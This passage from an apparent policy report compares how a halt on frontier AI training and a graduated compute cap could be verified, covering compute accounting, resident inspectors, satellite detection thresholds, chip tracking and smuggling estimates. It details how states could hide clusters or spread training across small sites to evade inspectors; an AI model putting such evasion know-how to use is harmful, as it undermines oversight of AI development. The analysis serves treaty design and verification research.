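Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. The operator declares a licensed training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors confirm by replay that the site's inference took 4.5 million chip-hours. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the training run accounts for 16.7 million chip-hours. About 400,000 remain, or 2% of the total. That is enough for roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, far too little for a run of 10^27 or even an unlicensed run of 10^25.

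The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. If the operator had reached 60% of peak speed during training, the declared run would have needed only 13.9 million chip-hours. That would leave more than 3 million unexplained, enough for almost 7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is still below the licensing threshold of 10^25 in the proposals for a cap, but it is almost seven times the amount at which MIRI's ban begins.

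Inspectors could guard against this by assuming that every operator is highly efficient. But honest operators with inefficient software would then seem to have spare capacity, and inspectors would raise false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help, which would also cut their costs. Inspectors have to allow for a wide range, since different workloads use anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of a chip's peak speed.

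Electricity meters would give inspectors an independent estimate of how much computing the chips have done. Inspectors could multiply the energy the chips use by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. That efficiency depends on the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moving in and out of memory, and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Inspectors could also compare the pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared work. Baker and colleagues conclude that methods based on outside devices suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing isn't a major concern.

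Network taps are also harder to use at a training site. According to Baker and colleagues, one tap on the links between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so inspectors would have to sample the traffic or analyse it as it passes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that building taps that can keep up with training traffic is still an open problem.

Regulators inside one jurisdiction could settle for a simpler check. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that developers estimate their training compute in two ways, once from the hardware they used and once from the size and training of the model. If the two results differ by more than a factor of ten, the regulator has evidence that something is wrong. But the developer supplies all the figures, so this doesn't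 detect careful fraud, and even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A run declared at 6 × 10^26 FLOP might have used 1.2 × 10^27, which is above the ceiling in the two most generous proposals.

Cloud companies' billing records are better evidence because they come from someone other than the developer. But they mostly give an upper limit on the size of a run, and they are weaker evidence if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group. Erben and colleagues thought a system like Shavit's could detect false declarations very effectively, but that the technology wasn't available yet.

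### Inspectors on site

States could send people to declared sites long before most of this equipment is ready. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already monitor many private commercial facilities continuously, and compare this with what an agreement would need at data centres. Resident inspectors could walk the halls, watch the power meters, check that nobody reconnects a cable and talk to the staff. The most thorough version would give them the same access as senior employees, which AI Futures Project proposes for auditors within the United States.

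Baker and colleagues treat staff as a source of evidence. Developing a leading model takes hundreds of people. Published contributor lists name 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. An agreement could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, let them see some of what their employer had declared and reward accurate reports. Inspectors could also interview staff who don't intend to report anything, since a large group may struggle to tell the same false story. If the operator also tampered with taps or meters, more people would have to keep quiet.

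Governments could start this quickly, but nobody knows how well it would work against a state determined to cheat. Such a state could restrict the forbidden work to a few loyal people and watch them closely. It may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Interviews would probably be more useful under a halt than under a cap. Inspectors can ask an engineer whether anyone has trained a large model since the agreement began, and the engineer will usually know the answer. Under a cap, an engineer might know about a run without knowing its total size or whether the company had a licence. Only a few managers may know enough to recognise a violation.

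### Which job is simpler?

A site that only runs existing models (inference) is easier to inspect than one that trains models. The operator declares a short list of models whose parameters never change, inspectors can replay each answer separately, and slow network links leave little traffic to record. At a training site, the model changes at every step and the links have to stay fast. A cap allows both kinds of work, so inspectors need compute accounting as well as the methods for checking inference.

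States could reduce this difference by allowing licensed training only at a few sites and treating the rest as inference sites. The extra work under the cap would then depend on the number of training sites. Inspectors would also have to check some training under the halt, since the MIRI draft allows approved runs in its middle tier.

The halt loses much of its advantage when its threshold is very low. Clymer chose his thresholds to slow AI development substantially, which is less demanding than catching every run above a given size. If inspectors could account for 95% of the computation at the site with 10,000 H100s, about 2 × 10^24 FLOP would remain unexplained over 90 days. That is twice the limit in the MIRI draft, but 0.2% of a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. At a site ten times as large, the unexplained amount would also exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the cap's licensing begins.

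A halt is therefore easier to verify at declared sites than a graduated cap if the agreement only has to make large-scale training impractical. But no prototype has shown the precision needed to enforce a halt at 10^24 FLOP.

### Which job exposes more secrets?

Inspectors could enforce the simplest checks on an inference site without learning much. Link limits reveal only the amount of traffic, which the operator can encrypt. A memory wipe uses random data. Replay is more intrusive, and the two rules differ in what it exposes:

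| What inspectors or their machines handle | Halt that allows inference | Graduated cap |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic volumes and electricity use | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters of existing models | During replay | During replay |
| Customers' requests and answers | During replay | During replay |
| Training code, training data and checkpoints | Only for the small runs that the agreement allows | For every monitored run |

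Baker and colleagues would protect this material by replaying the work in a trusted cluster. Inspectors would supply and guard the computers, while the operator would control everything that leaves the room, using shielding to block radio signals if necessary. The only information to leave might be whether the site had passed or failed.

Such a room protects large files better than short ones. Cankaya estimated in 2026 that physical isolation could reduce hidden leaks to a few kilobits per second, for less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. At one kilobit per second, copying a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 years, but a description of a new training method, which might be only 100 kilobytes, would leak in about 13 minutes. Customers' requests are just as short, and replay exposes them under both a halt and a cap. But the newest training methods, which a rival would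 probably want most, would pass through the room regularly only under a cap.

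## How small a hidden cluster can be found?

Inspectors can slow, tap and replay only the chips they know about. A state that wanted to break an agreement would probably keep some chips elsewhere, so the choice between a halt and a cap also depends on the smallest cluster that outsiders could find. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten tried to estimate the cluster size below which each search method stops working. For satellites, their figure is 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts (MW) of power, assuming that nobody has deliberately hidden the cluster. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the search becomes much harder, and at 100 it is close to hopeless.

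### What a satellite can see

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands beside the building or on its roof. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how that research organisation locates data centres, the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a grid substation distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

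A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The cluster fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers next to a small building therefore stands out.

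Operators normally cool a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents with air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or the ground that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and its air-conditioning units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft could take sharper pictures, but these would show the same ordinary equipment, and the suspected state can refuse to allow the flights.

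The best test of this reasoning is a program by Josh Clymer that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites are too few to show that small data centres can't be recognised. A program that could recognise half of them would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. The success rate on large sites also doesn't show how many innocent buildings the program would flag. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads.

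Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Epoch AI describes a standard Amazon building that can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, though a state that cared more about secrecy than cost could spread its chips out.

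Satellite images are also easier to use when somebody knows where to look. Epoch AI usually starts from company announcements, news reports or permits. After the *New York Times* mentioned a group of Amazon data centres in Mississippi, it found them by searching one county for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. It sometimes comes across one data centre while looking for another. But a secret site would have no press release, and its owner could leave out the backup generators because no customers would complain about an outage.

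### Electricity, sound and people

A data centre uses roughly as much electricity at night as by day, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Inspectors with access to the utilities' records could look for flat, heavy loads, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites.

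Inspectors could still work through this list. At five visits per working day, they could see 1,325 data centres in about a year. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and visiting 30,000 would take the same inspectors 24 years. They would also have to consider millions of ordinary businesses that run refrigerators or telephone equipment around the clock.

A state could avoid leaving such records by generating its own power, or it could refuse to share them. Other forms of intelligence are also limited. The heavy network traffic of a training run stays inside the building, so someone monitoring the internet from outside would see little beyond occasional downloads. Sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, which might help with underground sites, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they can confirm a suspected site but can't search a whole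 country.

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could be deliberately hidden, although they think it would be difficult at the top of that range. This matters for a cap as well as a halt, because 64,000 H100s, which fall within that range, could break a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in a year. But a cluster that size needs many builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk, while a container with 100 chips might need only a few people.

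### Counting chips

Inspectors could also try to trace where chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Public information was enough to trace 15.7 million of them to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

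Far fewer of the chips had a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI had located 15% of them. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which in late 2025 covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. An earlier search, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered 10–20% of capacity.

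Epoch AI's newest estimate is that by 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. This shows that a small team can find much of that capacity using public sources, but it is weak evidence about small sites. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists 96 sites with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of more than 150 MW each. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and warns that data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. Nobody has asked the owners of the remaining 54% to declare it, so it isn't hidden in the sense that matters for a treaty.

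The chip count is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on financial reports, prices and analysts' estimates, and most of its 90% ranges span a factor of about two. That error is much larger than the hidden share inspectors would be looking for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns the chips, which can be a cloud company renting them to somebody else, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. A treaty would need the manufacturers' own records. Inspectors could then ask each buyer to show them the chips and account for any that were missing.

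### Why tracking new chips holds up better

Inspectors can track new chips through the narrow supply chain instead of searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip through manufacture, testing and packaging, and having states generally refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement. Packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, is a further bottleneck because no other company packages chips at a scale comparable to TSMC's.

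An inspector who tracks chips from the factory doesn't need to recognise the final building by its cooling equipment or other features, so tracking works about as well for 100 chips as for 10,000. However, lower thresholds make theft during transport more worthwhile, because a thief needs fewer chips. They could also make small secret chip factories useful. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can build such a factory for frontier AI chips today, and that even a simpler one would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

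A more immediate weakness is that the method can't track chips sold before it began, and the stock of those chips is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, roughly half of all the capacity ever sold is less than nine months old, and starting to track nine months later would double the capacity that inspectors have to find.

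Rival governments would also have to trust the records. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and foreign suppliers' records.

### How much could stay hidden?

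Nobody has measured what share of the world's AI chips a government could hide, and the published estimates differ by a factor of 50. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer assumes 5%, based on intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment such as tanks and warheads, which had a median error of 15%. He thinks chips will probably be easier to count than missiles, but still finds it hard to see how anyone could be sure that China's government hadn't diverted 5% of the country's computing power.

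AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating that an agreement might keep unmonitored computing power as low as 0.1% of the world's total, though this is the favourable end of its 80% range. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that their owners could declare, according to a summary of his interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The remaining 1% would be harder to monitor, though not necessarily hidden.

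For each share of the 20.2 million chips, the table shows how long the hidden chips would need for a forbidden run if they worked together at half speed. It treats every chip as one H100, which understates the power of the newest ones.

| Estimate | Share | Grounds | Chips | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | 5% | Past counts of hidden military equipment | 1 million | 23 days | 33 minutes |
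| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 5%, as a rough upper limit | Chips that investigators might fail to trace | 1 million | 23 days | 33 minutes |
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez and Cox | 1% | Computing power outside large data centres | 200,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| AI Futures Project | 0.1% | Favourable end of its range | 20,000 | 3 years | 1 day |

If a state hid 5% of its chips and could bring them together, neither rule would offer much protection. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP begins to hold only near the most favourable estimate, and a ban at 10^24 FLOP doesn't hold even then.

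However, the assumption that the chips work together makes cheating look easier than it is, especially under a cap. If a state hid 20,000 H100s evenly across 20 warehouses with no fast links between them, any one warehouse could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take it about 64 years, so the state would have to build a much larger site or train over slow connections, either of which would increase the risk of discovery.

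Clymer's 5% seems a better planning assumption for the first months of an agreement, when inspectors would still depend on declarations and incomplete sales records. To get the hidden share down to 0.1%, they would have to account for all but about 20,000 of more than 20 million chips. They might eventually reach that level if tracking worked and the chips they had missed grew old, but it would be rash to base the initial rules on it.

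### Why MIRI added a memory limit

The warehouses would probably try to train one model together over the internet. MIRI added its memory limit in April 2026 because of this loophole. The original rule treated chips in different places as one cluster if their links were faster than 25 gigabits per second. MIRI chose that speed because it is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. MIRI assumed that ordinary internet connections were too slow for training.

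Developers have since found ways to train with much less communication. Each site trains on its own share of the data and sends the others a compressed update only occasionally.

A memory limit makes it harder to spread training across small hidden sites, because the chips at each site have to hold a large model, or their part of it, along with the intermediate results of training. The old rule limited speed but not memory, so a cheat could choose slow chips with plenty of memory. If each chip had the same 80 gigabytes as an H100 but a third of the speed, a site could hold 48 of them under the old limit and only 16 under the new one. The cheat would have to rent more buildings, connect them and send technicians to more places.

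MIRI thinks a secret network of this kind would need tens of thousands of sites, and that whistleblowers, missing chips or surprise inspections would very probably expose it. This argument is persuasive for a model as large as today's leading ones, but the estimate depends on MIRI's simulation of training runs larger than anyone has tried.

It is less persuasive at MIRI's own limit of 10^24 FLOP. Sixty-four sites with 16 H100s each would have 1,024 chips, enough to reach the limit in about 23 days at half speed if the slow connections between sites didn't slow the run further. If the connections made the run ten times slower, it would take less than eight months. Each site would draw about 16 kilowatts, less than a sixth of the power used by the smallest cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten considered. Inspectors would have almost no chance of finding it from above, so they would have to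 rely on sales records and informants.

### The same search, with different consequences

Satellites and electricity records would reveal the same clusters under a halt and a cap, but the amount of training a missed cluster could do would differ. The next table shows that amount for one year at half speed.

| Hidden cluster | Power | What outsiders might notice | Training compute in a year | Limits it could exceed |
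|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, difficult to hide | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 10^27, 10^25 and 10^24 |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a small building | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 and 10^24 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 and 10^24 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 |

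Most of these clusters would already be illegal because their owners hadn't registered them. But the smaller ones couldn't complete a run above a 10^27 ceiling in any reasonable time, while all of them could complete one above a 10^24 ban threshold within a year.

In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states could probably enforce a pause as long as a dangerous run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But the number of chips a run needs depends on how long the cheat is willing to wait. If inspectors assume a cheat will wait one year, the 10,000-chip threshold corresponds to a ban at about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The 10^27 FLOP ceiling in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* is about six times higher than that figure, which leaves some margin. MIRI's limit is 160 times lower than the same figure.

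The cap loses this advantage in its licensing tier, where a hidden cluster too small for satellites to detect could carry out an unlicensed run. Whether such a run matters as much as a banned one depends on how much an undetected cluster benefits its owner.

### Would a full shutdown remove the look-alikes?

Shutting down every lawful AI data centre would do very little to help inspectors find a hidden one from above. At 1 MW, they might confuse a data centre with a hospital, hotel, supermarket or cold store, all of which would stay open. At 10 MW, they might confuse it with a factory, a cryptocurrency mine or a data centre that doesn't run AI. A shutdown would remove the declared AI sites, but inspectors would already know where those are.

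A shutdown would help more with chip records and trade. A company could no longer claim that a delivery of AI servers was for its customers, and it would have no lawful reason to buy spare parts or hire engineers to maintain them. If the rule required owners to destroy their chips, inspectors could compare the number destroyed with the number manufactured. But if the production records were wrong by 5%, a million chips could still be missing, and inspectors still wouldn't know which building to search.

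States could narrow the search for hidden clusters by closing or inspecting other large users of electricity. Cryptocurrency mines would be the obvious candidates, since the 137 American sites have a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Without them, fewer sites could be mistaken for a cluster of 10,000 chips. A cluster of 100 would still be hard to tell from a shop with a large refrigerator by its electricity use.

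## What do inspectors lose when no training is lawful?

Inspectors would need sales records and informants to find a cluster of a hundred chips, and lawful businesses supply most of both. Critics of a halt argue that it would push training underground, where nobody supervises it, and end the lawful training whose records inspectors could have checked for signs of cheating.

A cap would also lead some developers to train in secret, if they wanted to exceed the ceiling or couldn't get a licence, but the rest could keep training openly. A halt at 10^24 FLOP would force every developer of models above that size to stop or train in secret. Scher and colleagues found at most 100 such models in mid-2025, so governments would know which companies to watch.

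### What would have to move

A developer training in secret needs data, chips, electricity and staff, and usually an existing model to build on. The data and the model are easy to move. At two bytes per token, a training set of 15 trillion tokens, about the size Meta used for Llama 3, takes up 30 terabytes and fits on a few hard drives. A model with a trillion parameters fits on one drive. Fortune (2025) described a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take them back to China. Malaysia's government was still checking the story in June 2025. If the story was true, the engineers used advanced chips without bringing any into China.

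Chips and electricity are harder to move, and how much harder depends on the limit. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in a year would take 64,000 H100s in about 8,000 servers. At roughly 130 kilograms each, the servers would weigh about 1,000 tonnes, and they would need 64 MW of power. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year would take only 64 H100s in eight servers, which fit in a van and use about as much electricity as 64 American homes.

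The hundreds of people behind a leading model would be hard to hide, but a run of 10^24 FLOP might take only a few engineers, who could keep their ordinary jobs. Still, a private group working in secret couldn't publish its results, recruit openly, sell access to its model or raise money from ordinary investors. Some supporters of a halt would welcome this isolation. They think AI advances quickly because thousands of researchers build on each other's work, and that small isolated groups would progress much more slowly. This is plausible for private groups, but a government could give a secret project money, buildings and staff.

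### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent for a ban on a type of computing is China's June 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining, in which specialised computers compete to solve numerical puzzles and the winners earn new coins. China had about 44% of the world's Bitcoin mining in May 2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), its reported share fell to zero in July and August, but was back at 22% in September. In January 2022 it was 21%, second only to the United States.

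The centre doubts both the zero figure and the sudden recovery. Its data come from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, and show where each pool's members appear to be. Miners can disguise their location by routing their connection through another country. Germany and Ireland regularly appear to have 3% and 2% of the world's mining, although the centre knows of no significant mining in either. Nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity within a month. The centre thinks many miners kept working in secret through foreign connections, then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. The best public estimate was therefore probably badly wrong for two months.

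The ban still had a large effect. The computing power of the whole Bitcoin network fell to 57 exahashes per second (billions of billions of guesses) in late June and recovered to 194, close to its level before the ban, only in December. Much of the industry moved abroad. The American share rose from 22% in June to 38% in January, and Kazakhstan had 18% by August. Inside China, the underground miners used off-grid electricity and many small, scattered sites. Their computing power grew by about 30% between September and January, though their share of the world total fell slightly.

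Mining is easier to hide than large-scale training. Each mining machine works alone and can use a slow internet connection, so a miner can easily spread machines across many buildings, while spreading out a training run would slow it down. A miner can also sell coins immediately on a world market. These differences matter less for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, because eight servers fit in one room. A worldwide halt would leave developers fewer countries to move to, so more of them might train secretly at home.

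The Chinese government has wide powers over the electricity grid and the internet, yet seven months after it banned Bitcoin mining, the country apparently still had a fifth of the world's total. It isn't clear how hard officials were trying to enforce the ban by then. The miners were also private companies hiding from their own government, whereas a treaty has to deal with governments that hide things from each other.

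### Smuggled AI chips

The evidence about AI chips is more direct. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

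The estimate combines two methods. In the first, Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then scaled up the total, assuming that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, and got a median of 530,000. In the second, it multiplied the number of vendors on China's grey market by the amount each sells and got 700,000. The results are close, but both depend heavily on press reports and assumptions. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10% to 80%.

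Other estimates are broadly compatible. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000. Researchers can document far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought 56 restricted chips, and that 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

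Running at half speed in one cluster, 660,000 H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in 35 days. But they are spread among many buyers, and selling them isn't illegal in China, so the Chinese government could declare most of them if it joined an agreement. The figures therefore indicate how many chips can cross borders when one country enforces a rule and another has little reason to help, rather than how much a government would miss when enforcing a halt at home.

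Smuggling also grew as the rules tightened. Epoch AI's median estimate rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and it attributes part of the growth to changes in export controls. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July. This growth is the best evidence for the claim that stricter rules push activity underground. However, export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips for any purpose. Under a halt that allows inference, companies could still buy chips for registered data centres, so they would have less reason to smuggle them.

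### How lawful records expose cheating

Nuclear inspectors have the most developed method for finding a secret activity through the records of a lawful one. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states don't divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. Operators report how much material they hold and every transfer in or out. Inspectors then measure what is there and compare:

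unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the month with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 510. If inspectors measure 502, they need to explain the missing 8 kilograms, the amount the agency treats as enough for a first bomb. The operator may have stolen it, but it could also be stuck in the pipes, or somebody could have measured it badly. At a large plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error comes to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and surprise visits.

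The method works only if the state has declared something. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel once. The agency's analysis of samples from the site suggested it had done so several times. Inspectors could take those samples only because North Korea had a declared nuclear programme and had agreed to inspections.

AI chips suit this kind of bookkeeping better than plutonium, because inspectors can count them and check their serial numbers. Journalists and prosecutors have already used rough versions of this accounting. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia listed only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI converts the missing 50,000 into about 111,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10^27 FLOP in about seven months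 running together at half speed. It also allows that none of them may have gone to China.

In another case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. They allege that the buyer ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers sent most of them to China. Neither case required anyone to know what the chips were computing.

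Trade statistics are another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 comparison which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons.

Such comparisons depend on the importing country's records, which would be less reliable under a treaty. Chinese customs officers probably recorded the servers because importing them broke American rules but not Chinese ones. If the Chinese government were hiding the imports itself, it could leave them out, and only the exporter's records would remain. The comparison also appeared about nine months after the period it covers, long enough for a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s to finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP.

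Accounting also misses a secret supply chain that is separate from the declared one. In the 1980s Iraq kept its declared nuclear material largely in order while it worked on a secret enrichment programme in buildings that inspectors didn't visit. The AI equivalent would be a secret chip factory, though today a state is more likely to have undeclared chips that it bought before the agreement.

All of these AI examples rely on lawful trade in chips. A halt that allows inference would leave that trade in place, so inspectors could keep comparing purchases with the chips they find in data centres.

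### What licensed training would add

Licensed training would give inspectors some evidence that inference wouldn't, including the logs, code and checkpoints of each run. But these records mostly help inspectors account for the licensed runs themselves, and a site that only runs inference has no training runs to account for.

Inspectors would also lose up-to-date knowledge of normal training, which matters more. By watching licensed runs, they learn how much power training draws, how efficiently developers use their chips and how capable a model should be after a given amount of training. If a company released an unusually good model and said it was a small one, inspectors under a cap could compare it with recent licensed models of the same size. Under a halt they would have only older models and the small runs the agreement allows, so they might accuse an honest company or believe a dishonest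 one. They would have plenty of current data about inference, but it would help much less with this question.

Licensed companies also employ the people most likely to notice cheating. An engineer on a training team might learn that a colleague has moved to an unnamed project, or that several hundred chips have disappeared from the schedule. Under a halt, some of these engineers would work on inference, where inspectors could still interview them, and others would leave. Anyone running a secret project would want to hire the ones who left, and inspectors might no longer know where they were.

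Under a compute cap, companies would be reluctant to risk a valuable licence, and they would have a reason to report competitors who trained without one. Permission to run existing models would have a similar effect under a halt, because a company caught training could lose all its income from AI and its competitors would benefit from reporting it. Suppliers also check their customers, although this doesn't always work. A Chinese broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of smuggling cases.

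Lawful training doesn't provide this evidence automatically. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that much of the best information about how AI companies automate their own research stays inside the companies. Disclosure rules cover very little of it. They recommend that Congress require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. One bill they describe, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would make developers send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on the risks of using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

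How much inspectors learn also depends on where reporting begins. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would require it from 10^25 FLOP, while MIRI's draft would require it from 10^22. MIRI's halt might therefore give inspectors records of more runs than either cap would, though all of them would be small.

### Lawful activity as cover

Lawful activity can also hide unlawful activity. The Soviet Union concealed much of its biological weapons programme in civilian institutes. Economists have studied the same effect in markets, notably the ivory trade.

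The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) banned international trade in ivory in 1989. In 2008 it allowed four African countries to sell 108 tonnes of stockpiled ivory to China and Japan, according to Princeton University's *After legal-ivory experiment, black markets thrive from greater demand, less risk* (2016). Supporters hoped that legal ivory would take customers away from poachers. Opponents feared that traders would pass off poached ivory as legal, and that the sale would make buying ivory respectable again.

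Rangers at dozens of sites record how many of the dead elephants they find were killed illegally. In *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, a working paper without peer review, Hsiang and Sekar (2016) found that this share jumped in 2008, when CITES announced the sale. They estimated that illegal ivory production rose by about 66%. Seizure records suggested that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%.

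Critics doubt that the jump in poaching was real. In *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016), CITES's own experts said that poaching had been rising steadily since 2006. Hsiang and Sekar had given every site the same weight, whether rangers had found two carcasses there or 300. When the experts accounted for the number of carcasses, the jump disappeared.

Do, Levchenko and Ma examined the same data in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?* and found the jump only at small sites, where how a ranger classifies a single carcass can greatly change the result. Reclassifying seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses found in 2008 made the jump statistically insignificant. They also found no marked change in ivory prices in Africa or China that year. If smuggling had become easier or demand had grown, poachers in Africa should have been able to charge more, unless they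 could increase supply at almost no extra cost.

Hsiang and Sekar argued in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016), their reply to the convention's experts, that a correctly weighted analysis gives nearly the same result as their own. They had also tested other explanations. For example, shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to explain a jump in 2008, and Chinese sales of gold, jewellery and diamonds showed no similar jump.

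The dispute is partly about which sites matter most, and the seven carcasses are a good reason not to rely on the 66% estimate. Even if the increase was real, the data can't separate the effect of easier smuggling from that of higher demand. The theory is more useful here than the estimate. Legal supply draws some people away from the illegal market but also makes it easier to hide in, and nobody can know in advance which effect will be larger.

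Under a cap, some developers who would have cheated under a halt would apply for a licence instead. But a developer who still wanted to cheat could more easily explain its purchases, staff and data as preparation for licensed work. For example, engineers reportedly carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, so officials couldn't treat such a trip as evidence of wrongdoing in itself. If nobody could lawfully train a large model, carrying training data to a data centre would be much harder to explain.

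Equipment that mainly serves training would also be harder to explain under a halt. Inference needs little traffic between racks, so an order for thousands of fast cables and switches would attract attention. Ordinary servers would remain easy to explain, because companies would still buy them for inference. A halt that allows inference therefore removes more of the cover for staff, data and networking than for chips.

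A licensed training site provides less cover for illegal training than a legal ivory market does for illegal ivory, because inspectors know where the site is and can account for most of its chips' time.

### Which evidence each rule keeps

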